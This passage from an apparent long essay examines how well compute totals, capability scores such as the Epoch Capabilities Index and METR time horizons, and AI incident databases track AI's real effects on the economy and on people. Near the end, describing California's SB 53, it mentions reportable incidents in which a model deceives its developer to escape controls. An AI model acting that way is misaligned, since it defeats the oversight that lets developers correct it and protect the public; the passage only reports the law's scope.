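The equal split between training and inference seems like the weakest assumption, because it rests on little more than anecdotes. Newer evidence partly supports it. Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly in 2025, but gave more of it to research and training in 2024. If the whole industry had moved from 40% inference to 50%, inference spending would have tripled instead of growing 2.4-fold, and inference output would have grown about 48-fold. Total production is less sensitive to the split, and its growth is enormous either way. It would have grown by about 1,970% with inference at 40% of compute in both years, and by about 2,570% at 60%.

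The choice of deflator matters far more. Korinek and McKelvey point out that official statisticians treat price falls of 20–30% a year as unusual even for semiconductors. If Korinek and McKelvey had used a 30% fall in the quality-adjusted price of inference instead of 94%, their estimate of growth in inference output would have been 3.5-fold instead of 38.5-fold.

The 94% depends on test scores, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between those scores and economic value is uncertain. People also use powerful models for simple tasks, where the extra quality is wasted. The price index follows the cheapest model in each tier, so it fits a customer who is happy with last year's quality and always switches to the cheapest supplier, but many customers pay for the newest model. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) similarly argues that speed and power may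 be worth a lot to users up to a point and much less beyond it, so 2,000% more output need not be 2,000% more value.

The paper claims much less for the wider economy than its largest figures might suggest. It estimates that quality improvements would have added 2 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025 if they had passed fully into final goods and services. It presents this as an upper bound, and doesn't consider mismeasurement of AI large enough yet to change the headline GDP figures much. Its concern is that mismeasurement could matter more in future. Better chips and free websites helped people do things, so human time limited how much they could add to output. AI might remove that limit by replacing human labour.

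The paper declares Korinek's conflict of interest. He has been head of Transformative AI Economic Studies at the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, since 5 May 2026, according to the policy brief that Korinek and McKelvey (2026) published on the same work. The paper is dated three days later, and he did the work as a fellow of the Peterson Institute for International Economics. An AI company benefits when people believe that the AI economy is growing by 2,600% a year. But the paper also argues that governments need these figures to design taxes on AI, which AI companies have less reason to welcome. Its components are set out clearly enough for outsiders to redo most of the sums, which is not possible with IMD's clock.

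### Testing compute against people's lives

The Peterson Institute's summary of the brief, PIIE (2026), urges statistical agencies to start building satellite accounts for AI, which are separate tables linked to the national accounts. Staff at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis have begun to work out how to measure AI production by the usual rules, and Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) say the main difficulties are deciding what to include and finding the data. Such accounts would measure production better, but they wouldn't show whether it changes anyone's wages or health.

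The data so far don't show whether computing power tracks AI's impact. American AI compute grew almost tenfold from 2023 to 2025, while productivity growth stayed close to its recent level. Compute may have little effect, or its effects may take years to appear. Even a correlation would be weak evidence, because any two quantities that rise steadily over time are correlated.

Researchers would learn more by comparing industries, but they would need to know who uses the compute and for what. According to Epoch AI, the five largest frontier developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest seems to go to cloud customers and to the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. A chip that picks advertisements counts as much toward the total as one that reads X-rays. AI and cloud companies could publish inference compute by industry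 and country. Researchers could then match it with the government surveys, polls and private data on AI use reviewed in EIG (2026), a report by the think tank Economic Innovation Group.

With those figures, researchers could test whether an industry's inference compute per worker in one year predicts changes in its pay, vacancies or error rates over the next two, after allowing for trends already under way. Compute would also need to predict these changes better than a survey of how often workers use AI, since the survey would be cheaper.

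Economists could use shortages of computing power to separate AI's effects from coincidence. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip has risen by about 30% this year as supply has tightened. If a cloud provider runs short and some customers lose access for reasons unrelated to their own business, economists could compare them with similar customers who kept it. That would give some evidence of what the firms that kept access would have done with less AI.

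Even a strong relationship between compute and wages might not last. If a unit of compute does several times as much work each year as it did the year before, a relationship that held in 2025 would be out of date by 2027. Researchers would have to adjust compute for quality before using it to forecast, and the adjustment would depend, as Korinek and McKelvey's does, on AI systems' test scores.

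## Do capability scores track AI's impact?

Korinek and McKelvey's quality adjustment is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and so is any claim about how fast AI is improving. A capability score combines a model's results on such tests into one number. Three of the best known are the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and METR's time horizon. These scores should relate more closely to AI's effect on people than a count of chips does, because employers care more about what a model can do than about how much computation went into training it.

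### Models that sat different exams

AI models released years apart are hard to compare because they took different tests. GPT-2, from 2019, would score zero on today's hard mathematics tests, while recent models get nearly everything right on the tests of a few years ago. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. They use item response theory, a statistical method that works out how hard each exam was from the results of pupils who sat more than one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to AI, and Epoch AI publishes updated results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

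The index gives each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the test is then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When C equals D, the expected score is 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, in which models write machine learning code for unusual problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both tests have a difficulty of 145.4.

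| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. The score is 20% when α(C − D) is −1.39 and 80% when it is +1.39, so the two values of C − D are 2.77 / α apart.

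A steep test such as ARC-AGI separates models very well when their ability is close to its difficulty, but hardly at all when their ability is far above it. On these figures, models rated 164 and 166 would score 98.0% and 98.7% on ARC-AGI, while their WeirdML scores would still differ by about two percentage points.

A computer estimates the tests' difficulties and slopes together with the models' capabilities, using whatever scores exist. Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs.

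Because the formula uses only the difference between C and D, the units are arbitrary. In the current index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. In the 2025 paper, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.81 and 1.97. GPT-5's score is therefore 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in the current index, but 46% or 35% higher in the paper, depending on the version. These percentages are meaningless because the zero point is arbitrary too.

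Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics tests alone, but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. So which company ranks first depends on the mix of tests.

### The Intelligence Index changes its tests

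Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of test scores. Version 5, which came out on 27 October 2026, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight | Private questions or answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces reports and files for simulated business projects | 15% | Yes |
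| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Runs office tasks across simulated business apps | 5% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes real software well enough for its maintainers to accept | 15% | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes computing tasks with typed commands | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research tasks with typed commands | 15% | No |
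| Science | CritPt v2 | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions, with credit for not inventing answers | 15% | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers expert-level exam questions | 10% | No |

The average combines different kinds of scores. On AA-Briefcase, AI judges compare reports in pairs, which produces a rating like a chess player's. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from that rating and divides the result by 2,000, so a rating of 1,812 counts as 66%. On FrontierCode, a score of 46% means that 46% of attempts were good enough to accept.

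When the top scores are close, the index's equal category weights can affect which model ranks first. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points and GPT-6 Astra 57, but GPT-6 Astra did better on both science tests. Based on the published scores, GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first if science had counted for roughly 35% of the index, with the other categories reduced proportionally.

In August, Artificial Analysis had ranked the older Claude Opus 5 first, with 63 points. A chart of the top score would therefore show AI getting worse between August and October, even though Anthropic had released a newer model in that time. Artificial Analysis had meanwhile replaced or removed several tests, and the new ones leave more room for scores to rise. It used 40 of the physics test's 70 problems, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in every attempt.

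Such changes make the index unsuitable for tracking progress over time, though they make sense for a customer choosing a model this month, who learns nothing from questions that every model gets right. Globaia, a website that charts the AI race from 2023 onward, stopped using the Intelligence Index in November because version 5 re-scored only the newest models, and it now uses ECI.

The revision also widened the measured gap between the leading closed model and the best open model, which anyone can download, from 3 points under version 4.3 to 12 under version 5. Stanford HAI had concluded from 2025 data that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had nearly disappeared. A government deciding whether export controls on chips are working would want to know which finding is right.

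It is more likely that the old tests had become too easy to show the gap than that open models had seen the questions in training. ARC-AGI would likewise be too easy to separate models rated 164 and 166. Private questions, which now carry 60% of the weight, guard against prior exposure, but the gap is widest on HLE-Diamond (37% against 68%) and Terminal-Bench-Science (34% against 63%), whose questions are public. The open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, has the top score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public.

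The 12-point gap depends on two further choices. The first is including Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had not yet released for download. The best models that people could already download scored 32, which is 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The second is that Artificial Analysis ran Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, where it spends more computation on each answer. At low effort it scores 35 instead of 58, at a tenth of the cost. A company that can't afford the highest setting may therefore be using a model that scores closer to the downloadable models than to 58.

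Artificial Analysis launched a second measure, the Progress Index, on the same day. The company describes it as a single scale that "stays consistent over time", estimated with item response theory so that people can compare models released years apart. Its design is close to ECI's, but it uses only the company's own tests. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. A headline indicator of progress would need a scale like this, because the Intelligence Index starts again with each major version. If the Progress Index works as ECI does, though, its past scores will still be open to revision. Epoch AI refits the whole of ECI whenever it adds models or tests, which can move old scores by a few points, much as UNDP recalculates past HDI values.

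### Measuring AI in working hours

METR replaces points with a unit that everyone understands. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it would complete half the time. METR pays skilled programmers and engineers to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, it fits a curve for each model:

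chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same curve as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's designers wrote for METR that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected an error in its model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the later estimates and the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model would succeed four times out of five.

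| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |

Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled, but the 80% horizon rose by four minutes. Both figures come from the same attempts at the same tasks. A company that can easily check and discard bad work might care about the doubling, but one that has to rely on the result would have noticed almost no change.

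The estimates for the strongest models are shaky because few tasks are long enough to test them. Of roughly 230 tasks, none took a person more than 30 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were better. This happened because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the tasks that METR has made public cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few published research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

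The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis assuming more uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense because if METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Changing the tasks affects the trend more. When METR introduced its larger task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

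On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

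People often misread these figures, partly because hours seem concrete. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. The model also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows it. The figure also applies mainly to software work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

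### Is there one capability to measure?

ECI assumes that a single number can describe what a model can do. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case", but they made the assumption for simplicity and to see how well it worked.

A single capability index works badly when people and AI models are on the same scale. Most people solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can fit both. In the summer of 2026, another group of researchers refitted the index with four skills instead of one and included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers. The skills identified were abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long computer tasks and various older question-and-answer tests. The best models scored above every human group on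 scientific knowledge and matched a skilled generalist on long computer tasks. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

The four-skill version predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than the one-skill version did. But it was fitted to results for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and test. Without extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of skills. Even with those assumptions, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently. The data show that one number is too few, but not how many are needed.

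Defenders of a single score can reply that it works well for comparing models with each other. The one-number formula explained, on average, 81% of the variation in scores on tests with more than 40 results and 71% on tests with more than 25. It also predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The exceptions were modest. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images, and Gemini models did the reverse. Models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, as people do on intelligence tests.

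I find this reply convincing for ranking models and much less so for judging their effects.

An employer deciding whether to automate a job compares a model with a person, and a single capability score does not work for that comparison.

A further objection applies even if capability has only one dimension. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that test scores can rank models but cannot show how far apart they are. Going from 20°C to 30°C is the same amount of warming as going from 30°C to 40°C, but nobody knows whether going from 140 to 150 on ECI is the same improvement as going from 150 to 160. Epoch AI's equal steps come from its choice of an S-shaped curve, and other curves can fit the data about as well while stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others.

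According to the essay, steady improvement in a model shows up as exponential growth in its METR time horizon, because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If hours measured capability directly, that 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5. Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in the horizon may not be equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

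A newspaper could accurately call the same progress gradual or explosive, depending on the scale it used. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, ECI rose 11%, from 150 to 166, while METR's time horizon grew more than tenfold, from a few hours to about a working week.

The objection undermines claims about the speed of AI progress, but not the order of the models or plain statements such as "this model can now do a task that none could do last year". The essay itself notes that replacing each ECI score with the model's rank hardly changes the results. But it argues that part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could have come solely from newer tests, which separate recent models more sharply. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and that other abilities may not have sped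 up as much.

### From test scores to work

Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a program can check them. Researchers also prefer to test models on tasks that a program can check. Capability scores may therefore rise fastest in the areas that AI companies find easiest to improve, and much ordinary work lies outside those areas.

METR's November results also cover some tasks that are harder to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of ECI, on real tasks from the institute, and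 none met the standard it expects of an employee. That standard is demanding, because a draft that an employee can correct in ten minutes would fail it and still save most of a day.

The most useful evidence comes from OpenAI, which uses its own models intensively. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 46% is an average of widely varying results. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

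An average like this depends on the mix of tasks. If a team delegated only those two kinds of work, the same AI would have a success rate of about 47% with monitoring as 40% of the tasks, and about 57% with monitoring as 60%. Researchers also choose what to delegate. If they learn to trust the agents with harder problems, the success rate could fall even as the agents become more useful.

OpenAI's figures also allow a rough comparison with METR's. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours inside the company, against about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% reliability and finds a far larger gap. Naam uses ECI scores to project METR's horizon forward and gets 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate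 of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes.

Some of Naam's gap comes from the projection. METR measured an 80% horizon of 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, far below the projected 26.7 hours. Some real tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But even 70 minutes is about six times OpenAI's 12 minutes, and it comes from a model released months earlier. METR expects a difference of this kind because its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and it has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. A week-long horizon on METR's tests is therefore no reason to expect that AI will take over week-long office projects.

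Better tests would narrow this gap but may not close it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect models to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. But a hospital that buys a better diagnostic model still has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes, retrain its staff and connect the model to its records, and a higher test score does not speed up any of that. If the paper is right, capability scores will get further and further ahead of AI's effects.

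OpenAI is a partial counterexample. Its agents' success rate doubled in seven months, and its median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Use seems to follow capability quickly when the people who build a model also use it, have no outside regulator to satisfy and can rearrange their own work. Few employers meet those conditions. Kapoor and his co-authors also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, so fast change inside AI companies is compatible with slow change elsewhere.

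The two views imply different outcomes for firms that buy the same model. Most customers get access to a new model on the same day, so differences between these firms in the following months cannot come from capability. Economists could measure how much output, error rates and hiring change at a large sample of similar firms after each major release. If capability determines the pace of change, most firms should change soon after a release, and by more when scores for their kind of work rise sharply. If organisation determines it, the differences between firms with the same model should be much larger than the average change.

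The same data could help choose between scales. METR's 50% horizon doubled from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, while its 80% horizon barely changed. The 50% horizon would be the better guide to how firms use AI if those that switched between these models began delegating tasks twice as long, and the 80% horizon would be better if they kept delegating tasks of about the same length.

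## Do incident counts track AI's harms?

Companies may take years to reorganise their work around a new AI model, but other people feel the technology's effects at once. In May a woman in Guelph, Ontario, reportedly lost $14,000 to a cryptocurrency scam that used a deepfake of the YouTube star MrBeast. Her case is number 1485 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. A count of such cases is an attractive indicator because it is based on actual events, while chips and test scores give only indirect evidence of what AI does to people.

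Other fields have saved lives by collecting reports of harm. In 1961 doctors noticed that the mothers of babies with malformed limbs had taken thalidomide, and manufacturers withdrew the drug. Three years later Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected side effects. Airlines have learned from reports of near misses since the 1970s. The founders of the AI Incident Database modelled it partly on aviation.

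### Two ways to collect incidents

The database dates from 2020. Anyone can submit a news article or other report, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part for the case to qualify. According to Stanford HAI, this process produces good records but is slow, and coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The annual number of incidents stayed under 100 until 2022 and reached 362 in 2025.

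Even the total for a past year depends on when someone checks it, because editors keep adding older cases. TechRound reports 346 incidents for 2025 from the same database.

The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automated monitor. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm can be to health, property, communities or the environment, or it can be a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of rights. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the software finds them:

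1. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups articles about the same happening into events and tags those that involve AI.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. The software compares each new event with the ten most similar ones on record, and another model decides whether to merge them.

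The monitor averaged 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026, according to Stanford HAI. At that pace it would record about 3,900 a year, nearly eleven times the human editors' total for 2025. Both sources track the same world, so most of the gap must come from differences in how they count incidents.

Double counting probably inflates incident counts. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gathers articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. A scandal that stays in the news for a month could therefore count several times. The monitor also sometimes fails to merge reports from the same day. Two entries dated 12 September 2026 both record the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI calling for slower AI development. Nobody was hurt, and the monitor classed both as hazards. Of 17 entries from 12 to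 14 September, eight were hazards, most of them warnings by officials, researchers or executives. The monitor's running total of about 17,600 includes entries like these, so it goes up when people worry more about AI.

### When an editor goes looking

The AI Incident Database is adding entries faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covered 101 new entries for August to October 2025. The next edition (Atherton, 2026) covered 108, and the edition for May to July 2026 covered 148. By mid-November 2026, entry numbers had reached 1828, up 210 in three and a half months.

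These are dates of entry, though, and many of the events are much older. Of the 122 entries numbered 1471 to 1592, only 41 concern events from May to July 2026. Another 47 concern events from 2025 or earlier, so they raise the totals for years that had already ended.

Atherton, one of the database's editors, says that reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led him to work backwards through local coverage, looking for cases the foreign press had missed. At least 15 of the 148 new entries came from Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. The same number of entries per person across the European Union would give more than 4,000, over twice as many as the whole database holds. The comparison is unfair because Kosovo had elections, which attract deepfakes, but it gives some idea of how much goes unrecorded in places where no editor has looked. Atherton warns that such clusters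 do not measure how often harms occur.

### Safer AI, more incidents

The recorded total depends on the recording rate as well as on the harm done, and the harm done depends on how much people use AI:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × chance that a harm is recorded

The chance that a harm is recorded is the product of the chances that somebody notices it, attributes it to AI and reports it. In the invented example below, AI's harms per use halve while the number of recorded harms quadruples.

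| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 100 million | 400 million | × 4 |
| Harms per million uses | 20 | 10 | × ½ |
| **Harms** | **2,000** | **4,000** | **× 2** |
| Share of harms noticed | 50% | 50% | none |
| Share of those attributed to AI | 40% | 40% | none |
| Share of those reported | 25% | 50% | × 2 |
| **Recorded incidents** | **100** | **400** | **× 4** |

A newspaper that reported a fourfold rise in AI harm would be wrong, because total harm only doubled and the technology improved. A regulator deciding whether chatbots may give medical advice needs to know the harm per use, while anyone asking about AI's impact on society needs to know the total.

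### Dividing by what?

Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes millions of reports of suspected side effects and warns that nobody can use them to calculate how often a side effect occurs. The reports do not include the number of patients who took the drug, and many cases go unreported.

For AI, the closest thing to an incident count with a denominator is a survey of organisations that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations said they had experienced an AI incident. Stanford HAI interprets the results as an increase, because the share of affected organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. But the shares with one or two incidents, and with ten or more, both fell. If we take the middle of each band and count "ten or more" as 12, the average affected organisation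 had about 4.3 incidents in 2024 and 4.4 in 2025, which is no real change, while the database's count rose by 55%.

Both results could be right. The survey covers organisations, while around half of the database's incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, and the victims of these incidents are often private individuals. The estimate of half comes from MIT's incident tracker, which uses a language model to classify every entry.

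Whether AI incidents appear to be rising or falling can depend on what they are divided by. Recorded incidents per year rose, while incidents per organisation stayed flat. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that the quality-adjusted output of American AI services grew 38.5-fold in 2025, and recorded incidents per unit of that output fell by 96%. The OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The output and news measures make AI look safer partly because AI companies sold more of it, or journalists wrote more about it.

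Measuring each type of incident as a share of all reports in the collection avoids the need for an outside denominator, but it shows only how the mix of reports changes. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of the coverage and others a shrinking share. Chatbot harms to children could become more common every year and still fall as a share if reports of deepfakes grew faster.

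### A school, a bus and a graduation

Each entry in the AI Incident Database adds one to the total, however severe the harm. Number 1492 is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school that reportedly involved an AI-enabled targeting system. Number 1503 is a graduation ceremony in Arizona where a name-reading system skipped some graduates. Number 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million. Number 1825 is a self-driving bus that scraped a stone wall in Japan without injuring anyone.

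MIT's tracker grades the severity of each entry across 13 categories of harm, which would allow a weighted total. Somebody would then have to decide how many minor harms equal one death. Separate counts of deaths, serious injuries and money lost avoid that decision and are probably a better use of the grades.

Slow harms are harder to count as incidents because they have no specific date. Stanford HAI describes a study of more than 35,000 excerpts from conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. The study found that users sometimes go along with harmful behaviour because they have come to depend on the system. None of these conversations would make the news on its own. A company that hires fewer beginners each year also causes no single incident to count.

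Such harms enter the count when a related event makes the news. The OECD's monitor logged the effect of Meta's social media on teenagers in September 2026, when Iowa announced how it would spend $126 million of settlement money, years after the teenagers had used the apps. It logged the risk that people will lose the habit of thinking for themselves when scientists published a study about it, and both entries are dated by the news.

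### Japan's breaches and America's outages

Two cases from this autumn show how much depends on attributing a harm to AI.

Japanese companies must report breaches of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. According to commission figures in Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), companies reported 1,256 cases of unauthorised access in fiscal 2025, which ended in March, and 2,094 between 1 April and 16 October 2026. Of those, 830 came in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with three or four a day in fiscal 2025.

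This count is much better than any in an AI incident database, because reporting is compulsory, the deadline is short, and one regulator collects all the reports. Better reporting alone could hardly explain an increase of this size. The count may still overstate the number of attacks, because one attack on a cloud provider can lead several of its customers to file reports. The AI Incident Database has the opposite error, since it counts one scam with 20,000 victims as a single incident.

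The figures do not measure AI's part in the increase. Nippon.com reports that AI tools are thought to have helped with many of the breaches, but gives no number. A count of AI incidents in Japan for those 16 days could therefore be anything from a handful to 830. The commission could narrow the range by having investigators examine a random sample of, say, 50 breaches for signs of AI tools. Even then, the count would include some breaches that would have happened without AI.

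In the United States the harm was just as clear, and most of the evidence suggested that AI was not the cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a series of failures in November. Microsoft's email and workplace tools went down on the 11th, and two days later a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. Outages at JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) followed. The government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its own.

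The NSA's outage is harder to classify. AI tools had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that this patching had left some NSA systems unable to restart. The outage could count as an AI incident under the OECD's definition, which covers harm that AI causes indirectly. It could equally count as a side effect of AI preventing a worse incident, since attackers might have found the flaws first. Neither the OECD nor the AI Incident Database records attacks that were prevented.

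Public suspicion of AI could raise the number of recorded incidents without any change in harm. When people expect AI to be behind a failure, journalists ask about it and editors look for it, so the share of harms attributed to AI goes up. That share was probably too low a few years ago, when few people thought to ask whether AI was involved.

### Why aviation can publish a rate

In the United States, airlines must report accidents, and an independent agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates the causes. Regulators also know how many flights take off, so they can calculate accidents per million flights.

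Pilots can report near misses to NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This brings in reports that people would not otherwise send. But NASA warns that because the reports are voluntary, they cannot show how common a problem is. The Food and Drug Administration gives a similar warning about its drug reports.

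Today's AI incident databases resemble NASA's collection. They are good for learning that a kind of failure exists, such as lawyers filing invented citations, but people use them as if they were accident statistics. They also lack NASA's protection, although companies can report attacks on AI systems in confidence to MITRE, an American non-profit, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Outside such channels, companies have good reasons to keep incidents quiet.

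Aviation also shows that a count of rare disasters is a noisy indicator, even when none are missed. The International Air Transport Association recorded one fatal accident in 2023 and seven in 2024, among roughly 40 million flights a year. Judged by fatal accidents alone, the danger would have seemed to rise sevenfold. But the rate of all accidents hardly changed, from 1.09 to 1.13 per million flights.

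### What companies now have to report

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of models above a compute threshold to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include the theft of a model or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They also include cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The reports are confidential, but the office will publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

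The AI Incident Database includes deepfake scams, false arrests and invented quotations, but almost nothing in it would qualify for the Californian total. That total should be close to zero in most years, so even a single report would be a useful warning, but the total can't measure AI's everyday harms.

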